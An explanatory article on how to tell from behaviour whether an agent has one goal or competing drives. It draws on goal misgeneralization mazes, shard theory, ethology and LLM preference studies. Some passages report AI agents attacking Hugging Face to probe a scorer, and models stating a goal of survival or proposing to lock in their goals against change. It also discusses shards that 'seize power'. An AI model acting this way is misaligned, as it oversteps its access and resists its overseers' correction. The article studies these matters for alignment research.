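# How to tell from behaviour whether an agent has one goal or several competing drives

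## What it means for an agent to have one goal or several

An agent, broadly defined, is anything that selects among possible acts, including animals, people and some computer programs. An agent that acts differently in different situations may have several drives competing to control its behaviour, or it may have one goal that calls for different acts in different circumstances. Psychologists, economists, biologists and AI researchers have proposed ways to tell the two apart by watching behaviour, though some theorists doubt that behaviour alone is enough.

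In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to steer a mouse through mazes. They used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The network was rewarded when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which throughout training lay somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the corridors competently, but it went to the cheese in only some mazes and in others ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the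 set-up under the name "cheese in the corner" and credits Hubinger (2019) with the original idea.

### Two explanations of the mouse

The network may contain two drives, one towards cheese and one towards the corner. The strength of each depends on what the maze looks like, and the mouse follows the stronger one. Or the network may have a single fixed scale of value, which assigns one value to the cheese and another to the corner, minus an amount for each step needed to get there. The mouse then goes to whichever has the higher total.

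Either story accounts for a mouse that sometimes goes one way and sometimes the other. To see where they part, it helps to write the single scale down. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, call the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner the decision square. Let the cheese lie $d_C$ steps from that square and the corner $d_K$ steps, let their values be $v_C$ and $v_K$, and let each step multiply the value of what lies ahead by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The mouse goes for the cheese when

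$$v_C\,\gamma^{d_C} > v_K\,\gamma^{d_K}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d_C - d_K < \frac{\ln(v_C/v_K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant. If cheese is worth twice as much as the corner and $\gamma$ is 0.95, it comes to about 13.5, so in every maze the mouse should accept 13 extra steps for the cheese but refuse 14. Step counts are the only feature of the maze in the formula, so how close the cheese looks should not affect the choice.

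If the mouse has two drives, how close the cheese looks may well affect its behaviour. Suppose a piece of cheese is two squares away behind a wall, so that it looks close but takes many steps to reach. If the sight of nearby cheese strengthens the cheese drive, the mouse should set off for that piece more often than for one the same number of steps away at the end of a long straight corridor. (The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so the mouse can see the cheese from any distance.) *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the research team's online write-up, reports that one member proposed this comparison before the project began. The team did find an effect of straight-line distance, though a single-goal agent could show one too, for a reason explained below.

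So the choice of explanation changes what an observer should expect in a new maze. Mini and colleagues say they study goals for this reason, because understanding a system's goals makes it easier to predict its behaviour in new contexts. The same need arises with far more capable agents. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated why some 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their report for the AI-evaluation organisation METR is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had to infer the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how an automatic scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

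### Goals, drives and contexts

A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about even when the route to it changes. A *utility function* makes the ranking exact by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent with one goal in this sense can still value several things. For example, a mouse that values both eating cheese and reaching a corner, and trades one against the other at a fixed rate, has a single utility function.

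A *single-goal account* explains behaviour by one fixed ranking or utility function together with the agent's beliefs, limits and noise. These additions can explain behaviour that seems to show a second drive. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network in mazes with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earned reward and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the network routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although surplus keys gained it nothing. This looks like a drive for keys, but we would also expect it from an agent that cares only about chests and still believes, from training, that keys are scarce. A maze with visible keys and no chests would help to distinguish these explanations, since an agent that values keys only for opening chests should have little reason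 to fetch them.

A *drive* is a part of an agent that pushes towards one kind of outcome and whose strength can change separately from that of other parts. A *competing-drives account* explains behaviour by two or more drives whose relative influence varies. The last phrase matters, for a reason that a little algebra brings out. Suppose one drive scores outcomes by a function $u_1$ and another by $u_2$, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum,

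$$U = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 .$$

If the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ never change, $U$ is a utility function, and an observer who sees only choices gains nothing by describing the agent as having two drives. The one-goal and two-drive accounts differ when the weights depend on the *context*, meaning the features of a situation other than the options themselves. The agent then maximises $w_1(c)\,u_1 + w_2(c)\,u_2$, with different weights in each context $c$. The accounts can also differ when an experimenter changes one weight without changing the other.

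The best-known account of this kind in AI research is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed first for human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. In its example, a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the preceding thoughts, such as the decision to visit. The person develops a "friendship-shard" that pushes them towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope was asked whether superhuman AI will resemble "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

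A *decision boundary* is the set of situations in which an agent is about equally likely to take either of two options. A decision square, by contrast, is a location inside one maze. For the single-goal mouse above, the boundary is every maze in which the cheese is about 13.5 steps farther away than the corner. On a chart with extra steps on the horizontal axis and straight-line distance to the cheese on the vertical axis, this boundary is a vertical line. If a cheese drive gets stronger when the cheese looks closer, the line tilts, because cheese that looks far away must be fewer steps away for the mouse to choose it.

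### Strict and loose versions of a single goal

How informative it is to claim that a mouse has one goal depends on how the goal is specified. In the strict version, an observer writes down a short, fixed utility function over outcomes, adds definite assumptions about the mouse's beliefs, its limits and the noise in its behaviour, and applies them to situations that played no part in choosing them. In the loose version, any utility function that fits the recorded behaviour will do. Such a function always exists, because the observer can assign 1 to each act the mouse performed, in the situation where it performed it, and 0 to everything else. The mouse then counts as a perfect maximiser whatever it did, so the function does not help predict what it will do in the next maze.

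A calculation shows why only the strict version can fail. Suppose the mouse runs ten mazes, each with one fork, so that there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible records of whether it went to the cheese or the corner. A strict account predicts the turn at every fork and allows a one in ten chance of error each time. If all ten predictions are right, the account gave that record a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A loose account has a utility function to fit each record and no reason to favour any, so it gives every record a probability of 1/1,024, the same as coin tossing. The strict account's probability is about 357 times as high. With two wrong predictions the ratio falls to about 4. With three it falls to about one half, so the strict account does worse than coin tossing, which no record could make the loose account do.

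More than one strict account can also fit the same behaviour. In a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a tall wall. When they moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Both "move right" and "move to the tall wall" explain this. Each is a short, fixed goal, and both predict the same behaviour on every ordinary level, so the researchers had to run further experiments to distinguish them. The results favoured "move right".

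The line between strict and loose is not sharp, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an outcome. Someone who drinks tea in the morning and wine in the evening need not have two drives, since "tea in the morning" can itself be an outcome they value. But any influence of context can be written into the outcome this way. We could say that the mouse values "cheese that looks near" more than "cheese that looks far", and so still has a single goal. Adding such a detail is justified only if it predicts something besides the observation that prompted it.

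A loose competing-drives account is just as empty, because an observer who can invent a drive for every act and adjust the weights as needed can fit any behaviour. A strict account has to state which drives the agent has and what strengthens each. Shard theory's rule is that a shard should become active in contexts like those in which reward formed it. This rule is somewhat vague about what makes two contexts alike, but it gives a definite prediction for the mouse. Cheese should attract it more strongly near the top right, where every reward in training came from.

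### When a signature counts as evidence

A *signature* is an observable pattern of behaviour that is more likely under one account than under its rival. A pattern that fits the competing-drives account is not yet a signature of it, because the pattern may fit the single-goal account nearly as well. The quantity that matters is the ratio of the two probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{drives}\mid S)}{P(\text{single goal}\mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{drives})}{P(\text{single goal})} \times \frac{P(S\mid \text{drives})}{P(S\mid \text{single goal})},$$

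where $S$ is the observed pattern. The odds after seeing the pattern equal the odds before, multiplied by that ratio.

Competing drives would lead the mouse to take the cheese more often near the corner, as forecast, but so would a single fixed utility function that gives points for every square gained upwards and to the right, plus a bonus for cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse gives up any points it could still have earned, and near the corner few remain. If the pattern has, for illustration, a probability of 0.8 under competing drives and 0.6 under a single goal, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 3. An observer who began at even odds and then saw the pattern should raise their confidence in competing drives from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

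If competing drives would produce a pattern with probability 0.8 and a single goal would produce it with probability 0.1, seeing the pattern would move even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of competing drives. Researchers can therefore get stronger evidence by looking for a pattern that a single goal would rarely produce than by looking for one that competing drives would produce even more reliably. If the probabilities were instead 0.8 and 0.6, not seeing the pattern would be stronger evidence than seeing it. The probabilities of not seeing it would be 0.2 and 0.4, so its absence would halve the odds on competing drives.

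Eight independent weak signatures at 4 to 3 would together bring even odds to almost 10 to 1, but independent signatures are hard to get from one agent. For example, the formula with exact step counts predicts no effect of straight-line distance, but a network with a single goal might use straight-line distance as a rough guide to path length. It would then show the effect in maze after maze, and we would learn no more about its drives from eighty mazes than from eight. It would help more to measure separately how well the network estimates path lengths. If its errors are too small to explain its choices, then a single goal combined with poor estimates can't account for the effect.

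There remains the question of where figures like 0.6 come from. Langosco and colleagues faced a version of it when they asked whether a program pursues any goal at all or is a mere "device", a fixed policy that optimises nothing. They compared the probability of its path $\tau$ through the environment under each hypothesis, and for the goal-directed one they averaged over possible reward functions $R$,

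$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each function. The averaging guards against loose accounts, since a prior spread over every conceivable function leaves little for any one of them. Each term in the sum has a single reward function, however, so the comparison does not test one goal against several. To obtain $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$, they mention training fresh agents to maximise $R$ and recording their paths, which they call intractable in practice. Counting how often such agents show one particular signature is a much smaller job. An experimenter who knows what a set of agents values, because the experimenter built them that way, can at least estimate how often a single goal produces the pattern by itself.

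### Three positions and the proposed tests

Defenders of competing drives hold that an agent's behaviour often varies because the balance among its drives varies, and that changes in behaviour across contexts reveal this. Defenders of a single goal reply that one fixed ranking of outcomes, combined with imperfect knowledge and some noise, explains most of the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. Sceptics hold that choices alone cannot show which account is right, and that an observer also needs either prior assumptions about the agent or access to its internal workings.

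Some of the proposed tests check whether an agent's preferences reverse with context, run in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), or violate the consistency conditions that economists expect of a single decision-maker. Others check whether an agent in conflict compromises between two attractive targets or commits to one, whether it dithers, and whether it restricts its own future options. The rest involve intervening on the agent, either to see whether the effects of two manipulations add up or interact, or to see whether its other tendencies survive when one is removed.

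## The case for competing drives

Reward makes a learner more likely to repeat, in similar circumstances, whatever it was doing or thinking just before the reward arrived. A learner that earns rewards for different things in different places may therefore develop a separate tendency for each. Shard theory starts from this idea. David Udell's early overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes the theory's aim as explaining how the "reinforcement schedules" of such learners relate to their "learned values".

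CHAI traces Pope and Turner's account of human values to reinforcement learning and to the theory that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next. Pope and Turner also assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out largely random. If so, genes can supply a liking for sugar but can't easily supply a value such as honesty, because no one can predict where in the brain the concept of honesty will form. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), which checks their account against psychology and neuroscience, quotes their denial that human values are an "incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives", though a learned shard is still a drive in the broader sense.

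### A baby and a pouch of juice

In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby's genes give her a circuit that releases reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice within reach. The reward strengthens what came just before, which leaves her with something like a reflex to reach for a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her view. She can't yet look for juice, because she has no picture of the room beyond what she sees.

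As she learns to predict her surroundings, she becomes able to represent a juice pouch that is behind her. One day she turns round and sees it, which triggers the old reflex. The reward then also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. She learns longer sequences the same way, and eventually she can imagine several courses of action before taking any. Pope and Turner describe her shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning that each shard makes some plans more likely. Her juice shard does this for plans that she expects to end in drinking juice. Another shard, which developed from friendly adults smiling at her, does it for plans that keep her near them, so what she does depends on both shards.

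In this story, reward strengthens the baby's thoughts about juice, and the baby has no thoughts about reward. Shard theory therefore predicts that an adult who still likes juice would refuse an operation to stimulate their reward circuit directly, because they can foresee drinking less juice afterwards. An agent whose only goal was reward would accept. Refusal would be evidence against that single-goal account, but an agent with a fixed utility function that includes juice would refuse too.

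A more distinctive prediction comes from the rule that shards are most active in contexts like those that formed them. Pope and Turner apply this rule to a puzzle from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner explain this gap by saying that people's rewarding experiences of helping children happened mostly face to face. A single-goal account can also explain it, because donors may doubt that their money will do any good. An experimenter could remove the doubt by making both kinds of help equally certain to work. If the gap remained, people might still have a fixed preference for children nearby, so the experimenter would then have to compare people with different histories. If shard theory is right, someone who had spent years helping children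 by letter or video, and enjoyed it, should show a smaller gap.

The theory also rules out some claims. Pope and Turner invent one, that people become timid among tall sunflowers, and point out that no ordinary history of reward would produce such a shard. Some real findings fit the theory badly. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013 that rats had learned to avoid a cue for intensely salty water, but approached it as soon as they were short of salt for the first time. Nothing good had ever followed that cue, so past reward can't explain the attraction. The rats do seem to have a drive for salt that varies in strength with the state of their bodies, but a large part of it must be inborn.

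### Instincts in conflict

The older tradition of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, examined inborn drives. Niko Tinbergen, one of its founders, argued in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that an animal's behaviour comes from several inborn systems, such as those for fighting and reproduction, each with its own triggers. In one demonstration, he put two neighbouring male sticklebacks, small fish that defend a territory around a nest, in glass tubes. He moved both tubes into the first male's territory, where that male tried to attack through the glass and the other tried to flee. When he moved the tubes to the second male's territory, the males swapped roles.

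The swap looks like a change in the balance between an attack drive and an escape drive, but a fish with the single goal of keeping its own nest site would also fight at home and retreat elsewhere. A single goal is a harder way to explain what Tinbergen observed at the border between territories. Males there often stopped threatening each other, pointed their heads down and dug in the sand, as they do when building a nest. Tinbergen called such out-of-place acts displacement activities, and thought they appeared when two drives blocked each other. Jan van Iersel and Angela Bol developed this explanation in *Preening of Two Tern Species* (1958). They found that terns at the nest tended to preen when the tendencies to sit on the eggs and to flee were roughly in balance. They proposed that each tendency normally suppresses preening, but when the two suppress each other, preening can occur.

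A single ranking shouldn't give this result. Suppose sitting and fleeing are each worth 10 to the tern and preening is worth 2. A bird that always picks the action with the highest value would never preen, even when the other two are tied. A defender of the single goal can answer that the bird gains by waiting to see whether the danger grows, and preens because it has nothing better to do meanwhile. Knowing whether preening terns keep watching the intruder would help test this explanation. The stickleback's digging is open to a similar objection, because Tinbergen himself thought that it had come to work as a threat, in which case it helps defend the nest.

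In *On the Functional Organisation of Drives* (1963), Erich von Holst and Ursula von Saint Paul activated drives directly, using electrodes in chickens' brainstems to set off two tendencies at once. Some pairs produced a mixture of the two behaviours, and others made the chicken alternate between them. In some cases one behaviour suppressed the other or the two cancelled out, and in a few a third behaviour appeared. These results are good evidence that a chicken's tendencies can vary separately. They also show that predicting what an animal with two active drives will do requires knowing how those two drives combine.

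Ethologists came to doubt that a drive has a single strength. Robert Hinde argued in *Unitary Drives* (1959) that different measures of a supposedly single drive often don't rise and fall together. For example, an animal that eats more after some treatment may not work harder for food. So anyone who explains behaviour by a strong hunger drive has to say which measure they mean.

### Interests that take turns

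George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, also came to the idea of competing drives, in his case by observing that people make a choice, abandon it when a temptation comes close, and later regret giving in. His experiments found the same change of preference in pigeons, some of which also blocked a temptation before it arrived. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) he described a person as a population of "interests", each consisting of everything the person has learned to do and think in pursuit of one kind of reward. An interest lasts as long as it keeps bringing that reward.

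The baby's shards can influence one decision together, whereas Ainslie's interests mostly control behaviour one after another. A smoker's interest in health prevails in the morning, and the interest in a cigarette prevails in the evening. The smoker can throw the cigarettes away in the morning to limit what they can do in the evening, or can adopt a rule and try to keep it. Ainslie explains the force of such rules as a bargain. A smoker who gives in tonight has reason to expect to give in tomorrow, so tonight's cigarette puts at risk everything they hoped to gain from stopping. He compares the smoker on successive evenings to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any one round but both do worse if cheating becomes the norm.

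Shard theorists have taken up much the same picture. LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the forum where most of this work appeared, suggests that sophisticated shards may negotiate with one another, and that this may explain akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Pope and Turner give the example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. Someone with fixed values for sweets, health and time could walk down the aisle and decline to buy, they argue, while someone whose craving grows at the sight of sweets has a reason to stay away. (A shopper with fixed values who finds it tiring to resist would stay away too.)

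### What should be visible from outside

Taken together, these traditions lead an observer to expect six patterns:

- A drive's influence weakens as the situation becomes less like those in which the agent acquired it.
- Preferences reverse when the context changes and the options don't. Hungry people choosing a snack for a later meal, for instance, pick the unhealthy one more often than people who have just eaten.
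- An agent with two active drives sometimes does something between what each would produce alone.
- It hesitates, or does something irrelevant, when the drives are about equally strong.
- It restricts its own later options while one drive prevails, to stop another from taking over.
- An experimenter can remove one tendency and leave the rest working.

No single theory predicts all six with equal confidence. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove much hesitation, because a baby who keeps turning from the juice to the adult and back reaches neither. They therefore predict that hesitation will be common in beginners and in unfamiliar surroundings and rare elsewhere, but the ethologists saw it in experienced adults at the borders of their own territories. Ainslie's account of interests gives strong reason to expect reversals over time and self-binding, but little reason to expect blends. Anyone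 who counts any of the six as support for "competing drives" in general is using the loose version of the account.

### Attempts to measure a shard

Shard theory is hard to make precise because it is vague about what makes two contexts alike and has no standard procedure for finding the shards in an agent. The host of the podcast AXRP described the theory as focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Artificial networks are the obvious place to look for a measure, since researchers can record every change that training makes to them.

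In a collection of short notes headed *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, Jacob Drori proposes a way to find a network's separate drives, or shards. Each reward during reinforcement learning leads to an update, a small adjustment of the network's numerical parameters. Drori suggests collecting these updates and training a sparse autoencoder on them. This second network learns to rebuild each update from a few recurring components, and each component would count as a shard. He calls his definitions "somewhat-arbitrary" and notes two practical obstacles. Every update can be as large as the network itself, so storing enough of them takes an enormous amount of memory. A few components also may not be enough to rebuild each update, though he takes some encouragement from Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning changes only a small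 share of a language model's parameters.

Drori only proposes this experiment, so it is not yet evidence that shards exist. If it worked, it could supply the missing measure of similarity. Two situations would count as similar under the theory when training in them changes the network along the same components. Before looking at the behaviour, researchers could then predict from the training record where a tendency should be strong.

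### Whether reflection leads to a single goal

All six patterns depend on the drives staying separate. An agent that can think about its own conduct may notice that it follows different priorities in different settings, and decide to reconcile them. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* raises a related objection about people, that the theory leaves out top-down influences, meaning the ways existing beliefs and plans shape what a person learns from an experience. The objection matters more now that some language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act.

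The LessWrong thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* sets out the researcher LawrenceC's earlier nine-thesis summary of shard theory and invites readers to reassess the theory. In the longest reply, a commenter agrees that shard theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, but calls it "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to more capable ones. The commenter expects greater intelligence and more reflection to turn such systems, by default, into maximisers of whichever goal or goals win the competition.

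Seth Herd describes how this might happen in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He imagines an AI assistant that splits long tasks into subgoals and checks the purpose of each one after finishing it. The same habit leads it back to the user's request, and may then lead it to consider why it follows users' requests at all. To answer, it may think through situations far from anything in its training, such as what its goals would imply if it ran the world. It may also notice that its goals compete. An agent that wants to make a billion paperclips and collect a million stamps has to decide which to work on first. Once it has ranked its goals, it has a reason to stop its future self from changing the ranking. Herd calls this a "phase shift" from liquid to solid.

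As of September 2025, Herd had found no study that directly tested how reasoning about goals affects a model. The closest he found, by Lucassen and colleagues (2024), tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served. Otherwise he relies on anecdotes. In long conversations, GPT-4o fairly often came to claim that it was conscious and had the goal of surviving. In one of Herd's own sessions, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, unprompted, preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Such cases suggest that long reasoning can change the goals a model states, but they do not show that one goal replaces several. Herd notes that a model might instead conclude that its habits imply many values in different contexts.

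Defenders of shard theory can reply that it already allows for a takeover. LawrenceC's fifth thesis is that "agentic shards will seize power", where an agentic shard is one that pursues its aim strategically in every context. One participant in the thread had raised takeover as a criticism and, on seeing this thesis, was no longer sure that it was one. A simple model shows how a takeover could go. Let a strategic shard have strength $s_1$ and a reflex-like one strength $s_2$, and let the agent follow the first with probability

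$$P_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} .$$

Two drives of equal strength each prevail half the time. Suppose one is a concern for health and the other a craving for sweets. The concern for health keeps the agent out of sweet shops, so the craving receives no further reward while the concern keeps getting stronger. When the gap in strength reaches 3, the craving determines about 5 per cent of choices, and when it reaches 5, less than 1 per cent.

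Turner has suggested a route with less conflict, in which shards that can predict one another compromise and the agent ends up with a utility function that gives weight to each. Since the weights would then be fixed, an observer would again see a single goal. On this reply, an agent has competing drives during its development but may end up with a single goal either way.

Other defenders doubt that reasoning can be independent of the drives at all. The planning and judging in a chain of thought run through the same network as everything else, and what the model has just written is part of the context that activates its shards. Researchers could test this view by asking a model the same question about priorities after many different kinds of task, letting it reason for longer and longer, and recording how it ranks the alternatives each time. If reflection unifies an agent, the rankings should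 converge as the reasoning gets longer, but if the drives persist, the rankings should keep depending on the preceding task. Convergence would be ambiguous, because it would also occur in a model that had one goal all along but judged it poorly when hurried. Continued disagreement after long reasoning would be more informative, especially if the model understood the question equally well each time.

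## The case for a single goal

Defenders of the single-goal view doubt that we need several drives to explain varied behaviour. An agent that always wants the same thing will still act differently when its needs or beliefs change, or when it has to give up more or less to get what it wants. An agent with conflicting preferences also tends to end up worse off because of them, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. Some tests suggest that language models do become more consistent as they improve.

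### A forager that eats and drinks

Consider an animal whose only goal is to survive. Let $f$ be the number of meals it lacks and $w$ the number of drinks, and suppose that its chance of surviving the day is

$$S = e^{-(f^2+w^2)/1000}.$$

With $f=6$ and $w=4$ the chance is 94.9 per cent. A meal would raise it to 96.0 and a drink only to 95.6, so the animal eats. After a second meal the two deficits are equal, and from then on the animal alternates between food and water. It is maximising only this chance throughout, although its behaviour looks like a hunger drive weakening until a thirst drive can compete with it.

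If the animal lacks four meals and six drinks, it should drink, unless it believes that a predator may be waiting at the water. If it puts the risk of death there above about 0.4 per cent, it should eat instead. Two animals with the same goal and the same deficits can therefore choose differently because only one of them has seen a lion. *Trust your gut* models a forager of this kind, which can die of starvation or predation and whose best action depends on both its reserves and how plentiful food is. According to the paper's subtitle, using the state of the body as information is almost as effective as optimal learning, so hunger can be a reason for the animal to change its beliefs about the food supply as well as a need.

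Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a general version. They describe an animal's condition by a list of quantities $h_i$ that the body regulates, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value $h_i^*$. The distance from the ideal condition is

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

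and the reward for any outcome is the amount by which it reduces $D$. (They call $D$ the animal's "drive", although it is one number for the whole animal.) They prove that an animal which maximises its discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the ideal.

With $n=2$ and $m=1$, $D$ is the forager's $f^2+w^2$. A meal is then worth 7 to an animal that lacks four meals, however thirsty it is, and −1 to one that lacks none. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that food becomes a punishment for the overfed. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with $n > m > 1$, which make needs interact. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, the same meal is worth 7 to an animal that isn't thirsty but only about 4.3 to one that also lacks four drinks. Thirst therefore suppresses eating, as if one drive were inhibiting another.

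This account also helps explain the behaviour of the salt-starved rats, which past reward could not. If the rats had learned that the cue meant salt, and valued salt according to how much they currently lacked it, they should approach the cue the first time they need salt.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated four-legged robots to gather red and blue food, which supplied different nutrients. Every robot had the same reward function, based on the squared distance from an ideal nutritional state, with small penalties for bad posture and effort. They varied the robots' metabolism. In one version the body could turn a surplus of either nutrient into the one it lacked, and in another it immediately discarded one of them. These differences were enough to reproduce three patterns that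 biologists have found in how animals respond to unbalanced food.

The researchers could also alter a robot's long-term diet by changing each nutrient's weight in the reward. They point out that discarding a nutrient is mathematically equivalent to ignoring it. So an observer who sees an animal neglect one food can't tell from its diet alone whether the animal has a weak drive for that food or a body that doesn't use it.

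The single-goal account can still be proved wrong. If an experimenter changes only the colour of the walls and holds the forager's deficits, risks and knowledge fixed, the forager should keep trading food for water at the same rate. The experimenter has to measure the deficits directly, for example with blood tests, because deficits inferred from how much the animal eats would fit any result.

### Why conflicting preferences are costly

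Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap they like. They start with an apple and pay to exchange it for cherries, then the cherries for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They end up with an apple again, but have lost three pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955). An animal that walks in circles between three feeding sites wastes energy in the same way, even though no one is swindling it.

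Drives whose weights shift with context can cause a similar loss. A parent might, at home, give up two units of progress at work for one unit of family life and, at the office, give up two units of family life for one of progress. After one exchange in each place, the parent would have lost one unit of each. Both drives would have been better satisfied if the parent had used a single rate of exchange everywhere. An agent that can foresee such losses has a reason to keep the weights constant, which is the compromise that Turner expects among shards.

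A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes the form the compromise would take. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) concerns a group of people, but the mathematics applies equally to drives. Suppose that each drive ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the agent as a whole does so too, and that the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its drives are. Then the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the drives' utility functions, with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the drives can still compete over them.

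The assumption that the whole agent ranks every gamble is open to dispute. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking. Suppose someone has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and would still have none if either came with an extra £10. (If they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer the holiday with the extra £10.) They might swap the mountains plus £10 for the sea, then the sea for the mountains alone, and end up £10 poorer. They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, which rules out the second swap without requiring them to rank the two holidays.

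Competing drives could produce such a gap. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes agents whose parts can each veto any change. If a mountain drive and a sea drive each had a veto, the agent would keep whichever holiday it already had. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that the parts would do better to bargain. The mountain drive could give way on choices that matter little to it if the sea drive gave way on those that matter a lot to the mountain drive. Enough of these bargains would fill every gap and leave the agent with a single utility function.

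The disagreement is about whether the drives can foresee the choices they will face and whether the agent keeps a bargain once it becomes inconvenient. An observer could test for the veto by checking whether the agent keeps whichever holiday it held first. A single-goal agent that finds swapping a nuisance would do the same, so the observer should also measure how much the agent must be paid to swap between two identical holidays.

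A coherent agent's goal also need not be simple, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the example of a robot that only twitches. The money pump argument gives agents a reason to acquire a consistent ranking, but only where inconsistency leaves them worse off.

### Consistency in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have such a ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, usually ten times each, and fitted a model in which the utility of every outcome has an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

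$$\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big), \quad\text{with}\quad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the gap between the averages, measured in units of $s$, into a probability. The formula describes a single ranking with independent noise. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The ranking predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately in larger models. Intransitive cycles also became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed one. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

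More recent models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in four subject areas and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They fitted each area separately, however, so the result doesn't show that a model trades animals against policies at a fixed rate. Nor did they find that offering models outcomes they ranked highly reliably made them work harder. A ranking can thus predict a model's answers to a questionnaire without having much influence on its other behaviour. (Other tests challenge the ranking itself, among them *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which makes outcomes from the original list better or worse by small steps.)

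In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out what they chose. They gave 20 models from ten providers three kinds of choice:

- between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, either tedious (sorting words) or creative (writing metaphors);
- between two questions to answer, from a set of 200, of which 180 came from the website Quora and the rest were synthetic;
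- between two professional tasks, from a set of 180 taken from the benchmark GDPval.

For the professional tasks, the researchers cut each model off after 300 tokens, or word fragments, but did not warn it that they would.

More capable models again made fewer cyclic choices. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between a model's score on an intelligence index and its rate of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67. But many models had a strong position bias, a tendency to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues dropped the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which is too weak to rule out chance among 14 models. On the professional tasks, dropping seven models left a correlation of only −0.25, and one at least that strong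 would arise by chance about 42 per cent of the time.

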